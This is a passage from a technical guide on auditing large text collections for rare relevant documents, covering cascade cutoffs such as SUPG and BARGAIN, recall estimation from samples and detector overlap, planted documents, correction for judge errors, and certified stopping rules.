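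An auditor using several detectors first has to combine each document's scores into one. Averaging can rank a document low if only one detector flagged it, whereas using each document's best rank across the detectors keeps the benefit of the union, because a high rank from any one detector is enough.

*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes SUPG, an algorithm that sets the cutoff from a labelled sample. The user chooses a target recall γ, a permitted failure probability δ and the number of labels s. The algorithm then works as follows.

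1. The cheap model gives every document a score between 0 and 1.
2. The algorithm draws s documents at random for the judge to label. It makes the chance of drawing a document proportional to the square root of its score, then mixes in 10 percent of uniform sampling.
3. It weights each drawn document to correct for the uneven sampling. A document with ten times the average chance of selection counts for a tenth as much.
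4. It finds the highest cutoff at which the weighted recall in the sample is at least γ. This cutoff is provisional.
5. It computes an upper bound U on the share of the collection that is relevant and above the provisional cutoff, and a lower bound L on the share that is relevant and below it. The raised target is γ′ = U / (U + L).
6. It finds the highest cutoff at which the weighted recall in the sample is at least γ′. It returns everything above this final cutoff, plus any relevant documents in the sample.

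Each bound in step 5 is the sample mean plus or minus

(σ / √s) × √(2 ln(2/δ))

where σ is the standard deviation in the sample. The raised target allows for luck. A sample can happen to contain too many of the high-scoring relevant documents, and recall measured on it will then be too high.

Suppose δ is 5 percent, the target is 90 percent and the judge labels a uniform sample of 10,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant. Of these, 90 score above the provisional cutoff and ten score below it. Expressed as counts, U is about 116 and L is about 1.4, which raises the target to 98.8 percent. The final cutoff must therefore be low enough for 99 of the 100 relevant documents to pass.

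Suppose the sample contains only 50 relevant documents, 45 above the provisional cutoff and five below. L is then negative, and the raised target exceeds 100 percent. No cutoff can meet that target, so the only safe result is the whole collection. L is positive only if at least eight of the sampled relevant documents lie below the provisional cutoff. A 90 percent target therefore requires about 80 relevant documents in a uniform sample, and a 99 percent target requires about 800.

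Sampling by the square root of the score in step 2 makes better use of the labels. A document that scores 0.81 is nine times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.01, before adding the uniform part. Sampling in direct proportion to the score would make it 81 times as likely, which relies too heavily on the model's scores. Kang and colleagues prove that the square root gives the most precise estimates if the scores are accurate probabilities. The uniform part protects against scores that are badly wrong.

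In one test, 50 of 50,000 images showed hummingbirds. With 1,000 human labels, SUPG cost about $80, compared with $4,000 for labelling every image. An older method uses the provisional cutoff without raising the target. It missed its 90 percent recall target in up to half of 100 runs, and its recall fell as low as 20 percent.

Kang and colleagues also set a cutoff for 95 percent recall using every label in a set of clear images. When they applied it to foggy images, recall was 54 percent. An auditor who sets a cutoff on the unfiltered corpus and applies it to the filtered one takes a similar risk.

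### Calibration without relevant documents

Calibration requires relevant documents in the sample, which is a problem when the auditor hopes the collection has none. If a collection of one million documents has 50 relevant ones, a uniform sample of 10,000 will contain no relevant document about 61 percent of the time. Without one, recall in the sample is undefined at every cutoff. The software can then either return every document, which saves no reading, or pick a cutoff without evidence.

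Sampling high-scoring documents more often helps only if the relevant documents score high. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) tested SUPG on the hummingbird images after they relabelled as relevant 100 images with similar scores. They repeated the test with images from different points in the ranking, including the very bottom. In some of these tests, SUPG missed its recall target in more than 75 percent of runs, although the permitted failure rate was 10 percent. The formula in step 5 is exact only for infinitely large samples, and it can fail badly when a few documents with large weights decide the result. The relabelling is artificial, but it resembles a case where an embedding model gives low scores to a whole type of relevant text.

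Zeighami and colleagues propose a method called BARGAIN, whose guarantee holds for samples of any size. They also prove that any method that samples high-scoring documents more often and meets its recall target on every possible collection must have low precision when relevant documents are few. With 400 labels and a 90 percent recall target, the version of BARGAIN with the full guarantee had a precision of 0.1 percent on the original hummingbird images. This was the same as the prevalence, so it had returned nearly everything.

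A second version reached a precision of 97.8 percent on the same images by weakening the guarantee. It first looks for the range of scores in which at least 2 percent of documents are relevant, then guarantees 90 percent recall only within that range. Recall fell only slightly on the datasets in the study. But in the collection with 50 relevant documents in a million, 2 percent is 400 times the prevalence. If the remaining relevant documents are scattered among irrelevant ones with similar scores, the weaker guarantee may cover none of them.

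### How much reading cascades save in practice

Several studies from 2026 measured how many language-model calls can be avoided in semantic filtering, which selects the documents that satisfy a condition written in plain language. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four systems on ten collections totalling 254,369 documents. The target was 95 percent agreement with a large language model acting as judge. Because the judge had labelled every document, they could also compute how many calls the best possible cutoffs would have avoided.

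Two of the systems, BARGAIN and LOTUS, use a small language model as the lightweight scorer. LOTUS sets its cutoffs with SUPG's sampling method. The largest share of judge calls that each system could have avoided differed by less than two percentage points on every collection, but with Qwen models LOTUS actually avoided 83 percent on average and BARGAIN only 49 percent. BARGAIN's stricter statistical test probably explains part of the difference. The study also adapted BARGAIN so that its two cutoffs had to be symmetrical, which may explain another part.

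LOTUS met the target in 982 of 1,000 runs and BARGAIN in 988. All 18 of LOTUS's failures came from the two collections with the longest documents, legal texts and screenplays. A third system, Task Cascade, avoided 79 percent of calls, but designing its own intermediate questions was so expensive that the total cost was 2.9 to 12.3 times that of having the judge read everything.

The share of calls avoided depended heavily on the condition being checked. When the condition was that a game review is positive, LOTUS avoided 98 percent of calls and BARGAIN 82 percent. When it was that a film's protagonist makes a critical decision based on false information, they avoided 17 and 5 percent. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast among medical abstracts. Studies of patients under 18 fall into a few clusters of embeddings, so judging a small sample from each cluster is enough to label the rest.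 Abstracts with enough detail to assess a study's internal validity are spread across every cluster, so most of them go to the judge. Text about subjective experience is probably spread out too, since it appears in diaries, novels and surgical reports.

Cluster sampling also works poorly for rare concepts. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the judge labels at least 100 documents sampled from each cluster, and if 90 percent of the labels agree, the whole cluster gets the majority label. A cluster in which 1 percent of documents are relevant would almost certainly be labeled entirely irrelevant.

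The judge's uncertainty helps predict how many documents it has to read. If the judge gives a document a probability p of being relevant, Kim and colleagues take the smaller of p and 1 − p as the expected error when a cheaper model decides instead. They sort the documents by this number and let the cheaper model decide as many as the error budget allows, and the judge reads the rest.

For example, a set of 10,000 documents might contain 6,000 clear ones with an expected error of 0.01 each and 4,000 unclear ones with an expected error of 0.4 each. A target of 90 percent agreement allows 1,000 errors. The clear documents account for 60 of these, and the remaining 940 cover 2,350 unclear documents, which leaves 1,650 for the judge. A target of 99 percent allows only 100 errors, so the judge has to read 3,900 of the unclear documents.

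On three collections of 10,000 documents, this calculation gave minimums of 109, 286 and 444 calls per query at a 90 percent target. The best method in the study that met the target on most queries used 2,080, 2,052 and 1,555 calls. Kim and colleagues call the calculation a lower bound, but a judge that always gives its more probable answer is predictable in principle, and a method using a model that takes little compute and imitates the judge well enough could need fewer calls. The calculation is more useful as a measure of how difficult a query is. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern when they selected documents by the judge's confidence. Perfect cutoffs could have avoided more than 95 percent of calls for every system on the documents where the judge was most confident, but less than 35 percent where it was least confident.

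Newer methods may narrow the gap. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering*, report that their system sends 35 to 75 percent fewer documents to the language model than earlier methods at 90 percent accuracy. It links similar documents in a graph and uses the judge's label for one document to adjust the scores of its neighbours. Irrelevant neighbours could therefore lower the score of a lone relevant document.

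These three studies set targets for accuracy, but meeting an accuracy target guarantees almost nothing about recall when the concept is rare. When Hou and colleagues reduced the share of relevant documents to 10 percent, the systems' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differed by more than 20 percentage points, although accuracy stayed fairly stable for LOTUS and BARGAIN. An audit needs a recall target, and the savings may be much smaller with such a target when relevant documents are very rare.

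### Agreement with the judge and agreement with the concept

A recall guarantee from a cascade covers only the documents that the judge would mark as relevant. Kim and colleagues state that they treat the language model's labels as the truth, and BARGAIN defines recall by the same kind of labels. The failure probability δ covers the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but not errors the judge makes in applying the concept.

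Suppose a cascade finds 95 percent of the documents the judge would mark as relevant, and the judge recognises 85 percent of the truly relevant documents. If the cascade misses the same share of relevant and irrelevant documents among those the judge would mark, real recall is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81 percent. It can be much lower if the judge also marks irrelevant documents. For example, suppose the judge would mark 85 of 100 truly relevant documents and also 915 irrelevant ones. The cascade can miss 50 of these 1,000 documents and still meet its 95 percent guarantee. All 50 could be truly relevant, which would leave 35 of the original 100 and a real recall of 35 percent.

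An auditor can have people label the calibration sample, as Kang and colleagues did for the hummingbirds. The guarantee then covers how well the cutoff agrees with those people's labels. If a language model then judges the documents that pass the cutoff, the auditor has to measure the model's recognition rate separately.

### The cost of reading everything

The alternative is to have a language model read the whole collection. This removes the losses from ranking and the index, so recall depends only on coverage and the judge's recognition rate. Hou and colleagues list token prices for four small and medium-sized models. The table applies these prices to six trillion tokens, split into 2,000-token pieces. Each piece comes with a 200-token decision rule, and the model answers with a single token.

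| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading six trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | $0.02 | $132,000 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | $0.08 | $528,000 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $0.10 | $661,000 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $0.29 | $1,920,000 |

Running the smallest model costs only about a third more than the $96,000 estimated earlier for embedding the same text with an eight-billion-parameter model. Splitting the text into 35 billion short chunks would more than double the number of tokens, because the rule would be repeated for each chunk. For a corpus of ten billion tokens, even the 27-billion-parameter model would cost only about $3,200, so an auditor of a small corpus has little reason to use similarity search to save money.

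For a large corpus, the small model can serve as the first stage of a cascade. If Gemma 4 E4B reads everything and passes on the 1 percent of pieces with the highest scores, Qwen 3.6 27B reads 30 million pieces, at a cost of about $19,000. The two stages together cost about $151,000, or 8 percent of the cost of having the larger model read everything.

Hou and colleagues found that small language models generally ranked documents better than a network trained on embeddings, which supports this design. They also found that the small models were overconfident and that the same score could mean different things for different queries. The auditor therefore can't assume that the top 1 percent contains every relevant piece, and needs known relevant documents to measure how many fall below it.

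## Estimating recall when relevant documents are rare

People who search a large collection can badly misjudge how much they have missed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers searched just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, with an IBM program called STAIRS that found documents by the words in them. They wanted at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each request.

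Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries. The lawyers graded the results and asked for further searches until they could state in writing that they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron measured recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling. Average recall was 20 percent, with a range from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. Average precision was 79 percent, so most of the documents the lawyers read were relevant, and they did not see the relevant ones that the searches missed.

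The missed documents often used unexpected words. Queries about an accident included the word "accident", but people who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting about it opened with "We all know why we're here". For another request, the searchers used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 others that retrieved relevant documents. A modern embedding model would probably find the documents that mention an "unfortunate situation", but it might miss the minutes.

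*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how the STAIRS study looked for missed documents. If a query required four terms, the researchers took the documents that matched some but not all of them and grouped these by which terms they matched, giving 2⁴ − 2 = 14 groups. They drew random samples from the groups, and the lawyers judged these without knowing that they were samples. Relevant documents outside the groups went uncounted, so true recall may have been below 20 percent. Blair and Maron write that they may not have found even half of the missed documents.

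### Why recall depends on unread documents

If a search finds R₁ relevant documents and misses R₀, then

recall = R₁ / (R₁ + R₀)

The auditor can count R₁ but has to estimate R₀. A careless search for missed documents makes the estimate of R₀ too low and the estimate of recall too high. Blair remarks that a sloppy evaluator "can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations". IBM claimed that its internal studies of STAIRS showed recall of 80 to 90 percent.

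Auditors can estimate R₀ from random samples, weighted samples or the overlap between detectors. All three methods need relevant documents, so an auditor of a filtered collection has to use them on substitute material. Auditors can also plant documents, which works even when the collection contains nothing relevant.

### Random samples

An auditor can read a random sample of the documents that the search did not return. If N₀ documents remain and r₀ of the n₀ sampled ones are relevant, the estimate is

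R₀ ≈ N₀ × r₀ / n₀

This works well for common concepts. But if one document in a million is relevant, a sample of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none. The estimate of R₀ is then zero and the estimated recall is 100 percent, however poor the search was. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a reason to take small samples.

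At this prevalence, the auditor would have to read about three million documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing one relevant document, and 100 million to expect 100 of them. At the prices given earlier, Qwen 3.6 27B could read 100 million pieces of 2,000 tokens for about $64,000, but its false alarms would greatly outnumber the relevant documents unless its error rate were extremely low.

Small samples also tend to overstate recall when they do contain relevant documents. Webber gives an example in which a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it doesn't return, so recall is 25 percent. An auditor who reads 100 returned and 100 unreturned documents will estimate recall at 31 percent on average. The unreturned sample contains three relevant documents on average. If it contains two, and the other sample is accurate, the estimate rises to 33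 percent, but if it contains four, the estimate falls only to 20 percent. About one sample in 20 contains none, which gives an estimate of 100 percent.

### Samples weighted by score

SUPG, the algorithm that sets a cascade's cutoff, samples high-scoring documents more often and weights each one to correct for it. The same weighting gives an estimate of how many relevant documents a collection holds:

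number of relevant documents ≈ sum of 1/πᵢ

The sum runs over the relevant documents in the sample, and πᵢ is the probability that document i was sampled. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A relevant document with a 1-in-14 chance of being sampled counts as 14 documents.

*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) describes a real sample of this type. TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, sets search tasks for research groups. In this task, the groups ranked 685,592 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron by relevance to eight topics. The organisers then divided the documents into strata by the best rank each received in any of the 20 submitted rankings. The table shows averages per topic, with weights calculated from the sampling rates.

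| Best rank in any submission | Documents | Documents sampled | Weight of each relevant document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | 1,063 | 1,063 | 1 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 7,813 | 552 | 14 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 73,182 | 552 | 133 |
| Below 10,000 | 603,534 | 553 | 1,091 |

Suppose the readers find 400 relevant documents in the top stratum, 100 in the second, ten in the third and none in the last. The estimated total is 400 + 1,400 + 1,330 = 3,130. A search that returned only the top two strata would have an estimated recall of 1,800 out of 3,130, or 58 percent. If the readers had found one relevant document in the last stratum, the estimated total would be 4,221 and the estimated recall would be 43 percent.

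Each relevant document in the last stratum adds 1,091 to the estimate if it is sampled, which happens in about one sample out of 1,091, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution over many samples is one, so the estimator is unbiased, but an auditor usually draws only one sample. If the last stratum held 50 relevant documents, a sample would have a 96 percent chance of missing them all, and otherwise would give an estimate of at least 1,091 for that stratum. For one topic, the organisers estimated 2,544 relevant documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 479 to 4,608. One system's estimated recall on another topic was 100.6 percent.

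The problem gets worse as the collection grows. If an auditor reads 100,000 chunks from a low-scoring stratum of 35 billion, each relevant chunk found adds 350,000 to the estimated number of relevant chunks in the stratum.

The method works best when the scores leave few relevant documents in the lowest stratum. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) cites earlier work in which the Horvitz–Thompson estimator measured prevalence more accurately than uniform sampling. An embedding model that scores scenes like Marta's second plate no higher than random text would remove much of this advantage. The auditor also has to give every document some chance of selection. In Blair and Maron's study, documents outside the 14 groups had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their exclusion.

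### The overlap between two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of a second catch carry marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply this method, capture-recapture, to searches by two people. For two detectors, A and B, the basic formula is

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

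Suppose detector A finds 80 relevant documents, detector B finds 60, and 48 documents are in both sets. B has found 48 of A's 80, or 60 percent. If B also finds 60 percent of all relevant documents, its 60 are part of a total of about 100. The two detectors together have found 92, so they have missed about eight.

Suppose the collection contains 30 more relevant documents that neither detector can find, such as diary entries in a cipher. The counts are still 80, 60 and 48, so the estimate remains 100. But the true total is 130, and the combined recall is 71 percent instead of 92 percent.

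The estimate can be too low even if the detectors have some chance of finding every document. Suppose there are 100 easy documents that each detector finds 90 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones that each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each detector finds 100 documents, and 82 of these are found by both (81 easy and one hard). The formula gives a total of 122, but the true total is 200. Together the detectors find 118 documents, so the auditor would report a recall of 97 percent when it was 59 percent.

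Detectors that specialise in different documents produce the opposite error. If one mostly finds philosophy papers and the other mostly finds diary entries, their finds overlap little and the formula overestimates the total. This error is safer in an audit because it makes recall look worse than it is. An auditor can therefore learn something from pairing a word search with a sparse autoencoder, but very little from pairing two similar embedding models.

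Small overlaps make the estimate unreliable. If A finds five documents and B finds four, with three in common, the basic formula implies that 0.7 documents are missing. Webster and Kemp derive a more careful average for the number missing:

(found only by A + 1) × (found only by B + 1) / (found by both − 2)

This gives 3 × 2 / 1 = 6. The derivation treats every possible total as equally likely beforehand, an assumption that strongly affects the result when there are so few finds. For the example with 80, 60 and 48, the average is 9.3, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the two formulas give nearly the same result. If the detectors have no finds in common, the basic formula divides by zero.

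With three or more detectors, an auditor can use Chao's estimator. If f₁ documents were found by exactly one detector and f₂ by exactly two, the estimate is that the detectors all missed about f₁² / (2f₂) documents. For example, if 40 documents were found by exactly one detector and 20 by exactly two, the estimate is 40 missed documents. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that versions of the estimator worked well in simulated document reviews. The estimator allows for some documents being harder to find than others, but it too leaves out documents that no detector can find.

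### Planted documents

An auditor can insert known relevant documents into the collection and count how many the audit finds. If the audit has a chance r of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all n of them with probability

rⁿ

An audit with 95 percent recall has a 4.8 percent chance (0.95^59) of finding all 59 planted documents, and an audit with lower recall has a smaller chance. Finding all 59 therefore supports a recall of at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence level, supporting a recall of at least 99 percent takes 299 planted documents with no misses, and 99.9 percent takes 2,995. If the audit misses one document, the auditor needs 93 planted documents instead of 59 to support 95 percent.

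By the same formula, the four known incidents that Anthropic's wider scan found again support a recall of only 47 percent.

The result applies only to documents like the planted ones. If a fifth of the real relevant documents are of a kind that nobody planted, and the audit misses all of them, 95 percent recall on the rest means 76 percent overall. The planted documents also have to differ from one another. If all 59 are paraphrases of "the robot was afraid", the audit will probably find all of them or none, so they amount to little more than one test.

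An auditor who wants a result for each kind of document needs enough plants of each kind. If ten of the 59 plants are scenes from fiction, finding all ten supports a recall of only 74 percent for such scenes. Supporting 95 percent for each of six kinds (denials, diary entries, fiction, medical reports, French text and program code) would take 6 × 59 = 354 plants.

The auditor should insert the planted documents into the raw files before the software cuts them into chunks, because a plant that enters as a separate chunk skips the steps where the audit might lose it. The official's remark about feeling sick should appear in the middle of a long memo on harbour fees, as it might in real data. The judge must not know which documents are plants, and the auditor must keep an exact list of the plants so that someone can remove them before a model trains on the collection.

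If the collection has been filtered, the auditor can run candidate documents through the same filter and plant only those that pass, since any real relevant documents still in the collection also passed it.

The person who wrote the queries is a poor choice to write the planted documents, because the same examples will come to mind for both. Writers who have not seen the queries are better, particularly if they have varied backgrounds, such as a nurse, a novelist and a native speaker of French. A language model can write thousands of plants cheaply, but they may share a style that makes them unusually easy or hard to find. Real documents avoid this problem, and an auditor can collect them by having people read material from the same sources, although this takes a lot of reading when the concept is rare.

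A red team tries to write relevant documents that the audit will miss. Blair argues that an evaluator should look hard for evidence against a search system instead of trying to confirm that it works, and a red team does this. The misses show the auditor which queries or detectors to add, but they do not estimate recall, because the team chose the hardest cases it could think of. An audit that misses 30 of the team's 50 documents could still have 95 percent recall on ordinary text.

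Once the auditor has changed the search in response to these misses, the same documents can no longer test it. The auditor needs new planted documents, preferably from writers who don't know about the changes. If a red team tries hard and gets nothing past the audit, that is good evidence that the search works, but it can't be converted into a recall figure because nobody knows how the red team's documents compare with the real ones.

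### Errors by the judge

All of these estimates depend on a judge's decisions. Blair and Maron sent the lawyers some sets of documents more than once and found their judgments almost perfectly consistent. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, had a state archivist re-review 2,798 of the 401,960 emails he had previously classified. He disagreed with his earlier decision on 901. The sample was stratified, so this is not his overall error rate, but it is a reason not to treat even an expert's labels as the truth.

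To correct for a judge's errors, the auditor needs two rates. One is the recognition rate, which statisticians call sensitivity. The other, specificity, is the share of irrelevant documents that the judge marks as irrelevant. If q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity and θ the true prevalence, the judge marks a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

of the documents as relevant. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to language models:

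θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic values for sensitivity and specificity. GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 pairs labelled similar (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of 94 labelled dissimilar (specificity 0.968). If a judge with these rates marks 10 percent of documents as relevant, the corrected prevalence is 8.1 percent. If it marks 2 percent, the corrected prevalence is −1.4 percent, which is impossible. At this specificity, the judge should flag about 3.2 percent of documents even when none are relevant, so the measured specificity must be wrong for this collection.

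The error rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to the result. The study of reviewers allows for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, which happens when the judge does little better than guessing.

When a concept is rare, the judge's specificity matters most. Suppose a search of one million documents returns 1,000, including 80 of the 100 relevant ones. A judge with perfect sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity then reads all one million. It correctly marks the 20 missed documents as relevant, but it also marks about 1,000 irrelevant documents that the search did not return. Estimated recall is then about 7 percent, although true recall is 80 percent.

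The correction formula helps little here, because measuring such a small false alarm rate precisely takes a huge number of labelled documents. It is easier to have people check every document the judge marks as relevant. If they make no mistakes, this removes the false alarms, and the auditor only has to divide the number of confirmed documents by the judge's sensitivity.

If a judge overlooks the same share of relevant documents above and below the cutoff, R₁ and R₀ estimated from a random or weighted sample fall by the same proportion, and the ratio stays correct. Cormack and Grossman call this ratio system recall, which counts a document as found once the search has shown it to the judge. End-to-end recall also requires the judge to recognise the document, so the auditor has to multiply system recall by the judge's sensitivity. If the judge overlooks a larger share of the relevant documents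 below the cutoff, where the oblique examples tend to be, the ratio overstates system recall too.

In capture-recapture, documents that the judge rejects are removed from both detectors' lists. If the lists then contain 80 and 60 documents, with 48 on both, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 relevant documents. If the judge recognises only 80 percent of relevant documents, whichever detector found them, the corrected estimate is 100 / 0.8 = 125. False alarms usually appear on only one list, which raises the estimated total.

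Recall estimates from planted documents need no correction if the auditor counts a document as found only when the judge marks it as relevant. A judge that marked everything as relevant would pass this test, so the auditor should also report the judge's false alarms.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, separates errors in judging relevance from errors in the search. After the initial screening, a second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded records. The results implied that about 21 relevant papers remained among the 469 unchecked records, and that the screening had kept 98.6 percent of the relevant papers in the search results. The review states that this figure does not cover papers its queries never returned.

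All these corrections assume that the judge's error rates are the same for the labelled documents and the rest, but the Olmo 3 study showed that sensitivity can vary with the kind of match. If the judge marks nothing as relevant, the auditor cannot tell from that result whether there were no relevant documents or the judge missed them all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed transaction agent. It concludes that, without independent human data, a reported rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate.

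### Pooled judgments in published benchmarks

An embedding model's recall on a public benchmark may mislead an auditor, because it usually counts only the relevant documents that somebody has judged. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that people judged every document for every topic in the earliest test collections, which is practical only when a collection is small. For larger collections, the organisers pool the top results of several search systems and have people judge those.

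Benchmark organisers don't use random samples, although these would be fairer. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of the TREC-COVID benchmark, explains that relevant documents are usually so rare that a random sample small enough to judge would be expected to contain none. Most scoring methods then treat every unjudged document as irrelevant.

Counting only the pooled documents usually inflates recall. Suppose a collection has 200 relevant documents and the pool contains 100 of them. A new system finds 80 of the pooled documents and 10 of the others. Its published recall is 80 percent (80 of 100), but its true recall is 45 percent (90 of 200). Published recall would be too low if a system found a larger share of the unpooled documents than of the pooled ones, but this is less likely because documents that several systems missed tend to be hard to find.

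The TREC 2010 Legal Track shows how much a pool can leave out. For one topic, the organisers estimated that 67,938 documents were relevant. A pool of the top 100 results from each of 20 rankings would contain at most 2,000 documents, so it could have held only about 3 percent of the relevant ones. The organisers could make this estimate only because they had also sampled documents outside the pool.

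*Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes two alternatives to counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. Researchers can remove them from the ranking or report the range of scores that would be possible if they were judged. Both methods have drawbacks, and removing unjudged documents does not identify the relevant ones among them.

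*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured how pooling affects comparisons between search models. For each of six model families, it treated as irrelevant the documents that only that family had contributed to the pool. On TREC-COVID, this lowered nDCG@10 by up to 5.5 points out of 100 and reversed the order of ten pairs of models. On NQ, another benchmark, it reversed none, because the families' results overlapped more. Judging the new documents whenever a model joined the comparison removed all 19 reversals across the benchmarks.

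That solution makes comparisons between the models fairer, but it does not measure their recall. A relevant document that none of the six families retrieves never reaches the judge, so it is missing from the total number of relevant documents used to calculate every model's recall.

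## Turning an estimate into a certified bound

An auditor can estimate recall at 90 percent when it is 60 percent, because the random sample happened to contain too few of the documents that the search missed. A certificate limits how often such errors lead to a false claim. To produce one, the auditor follows a fixed procedure that ends in a claim such as "recall is at least 80 percent" or "the search missed fewer than 250 relevant documents". At 95 percent confidence, at most one in 20 possible random samples leads to a false claim, whatever the collection contains.

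The 95 percent describes the procedure, not any single result. If an auditor tests 100 collections that all fall short of the target, about five may pass by chance, and every certificate issued will be false.

Most of the procedures come from research on legal and medical document review. Reviewers in both fields use technology-assisted review, in which a program ranks the unread documents by predicted relevance, people judge the top ones, and the program updates its ranking from their decisions. Reviewers need a rule for when to stop. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, note that courts have sanctioned parties who failed to reach the recall they had promised.

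### Elusion tests and repeated looks

In an elusion test, the auditor reads a random sample of the documents that the search did not return. Elusion is the share of all unreturned documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate it to within two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number among lawyers. Under one rule of thumb, reviewers stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 more for each relevant one found.

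Low elusion does not imply high recall. Suppose one million emails remain unread and 1 percent of them are relevant, so the search missed 10,000. If it found 90,000, recall is 90 percent, but if it found 2,000, recall is 17 percent. When a concept is rare, elusion will be low even if the search found nothing, because almost no document in the collection is relevant.

A common version of the test, "accept on zero", passes the search if the sample contains no relevant documents. If it contains some, the reviewers add them to the search model's training data, continue the search and later draw a new sample. Lewis and colleagues explain that repeating the test in this way invalidates the guarantee. When elusion is 0.1 percent, a sample of 3,000 has a 5 percent chance of containing no relevant documents. If ten rounds of further searching barely reduce elusion, the chance that at least one of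 the ten samples passes is about 40 percent.

The same bias arises when reviewers estimate recall after every batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. They tend to stop too early because each new estimate gives them another chance to stop. Lewis and colleagues show this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50 percent. The reviewers set aside a random sample of ten documents and stop when they have come across five of them. On average, the fifth of ten random documents lies 5/11 of the way through the collection, so average recall at the stopping point is about 45 percent.

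### The quantile rule

Lewis and colleagues avoid this bias by fixing the stopping event in advance. Their quantile rule works as follows.

1. Choose a target recall t and a confidence level, here 95 percent.
2. Draw documents at random from the whole collection and have people judge them until the sample contains r relevant ones. Different people should carry out the main review, so that knowledge of the sample doesn't influence it.
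3. Find the smallest whole number j for which

   Σ C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

   where k runs from 0 to j − 1 and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r.
4. Run the review and count the relevant sample documents as it reaches them.
5. Stop when it reaches the j-th one.

With a target of 80 percent, the rule fails only if the review stops before finding 80 percent of the relevant documents. This requires at least j of the r sample documents to be among the first 80 percent of relevant documents that the review would reach. Each sample document has about an 80 percent chance of being in that group, and step 3 picks j so that the chance of j or more being in it is at most 5 percent. The reviewers can check their progress as often as they like, because the review stops only when it finds the j-th sample document.

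For a recall target of 80 percent, the sample must contain at least 14 relevant documents, and the review has to find all of them. The chance of stopping early is then 0.8^14, or 4.4 percent. With 13 documents it is 5.5 percent, which is too high for a certificate. With a larger sample, the review can miss some of the relevant documents, as these values from Lewis and colleagues show.

| Relevant documents in the sample (r) | Number the review must reach (j) | Share of the sample |
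| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The certified recall is 80 percent in all six rows, but a review with a larger sample usually stops sooner. When the sample has only 14 relevant documents, one oddly worded text or one mistake in judging the sample can force the reviewers to read almost everything. In one test on news stories, the longest of 100 runs required 14 times as much reading with 14 relevant documents as with 30.

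The extra relevant documents take a lot of work to find when the concept is rare. In the rarest category that Lewis and colleagues tested, finding each relevant document meant going through about 410 irrelevant ones, and the smallest sample required the least work. If one document in a million is relevant, finding even 14 takes a random sample of about 14 million. Estimating recall to within five percentage points would take far more, since Yang and colleagues calculate that it requires about 385 relevant documents.

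Lewis and colleagues point out that the rule can also set a cutoff in a finished ranking, such as semantic search results. The auditor finds the rank of each relevant document in the sample, and the judge reads down to the j-th of these. If the sample has 14 relevant documents and one is a scene like Marta's second plate at rank 700 million, the judge has to read 700 million documents. Planted documents can replace the sampled ones, but the certificate then covers only documents like the planted ones.

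### The hypergeometric rule

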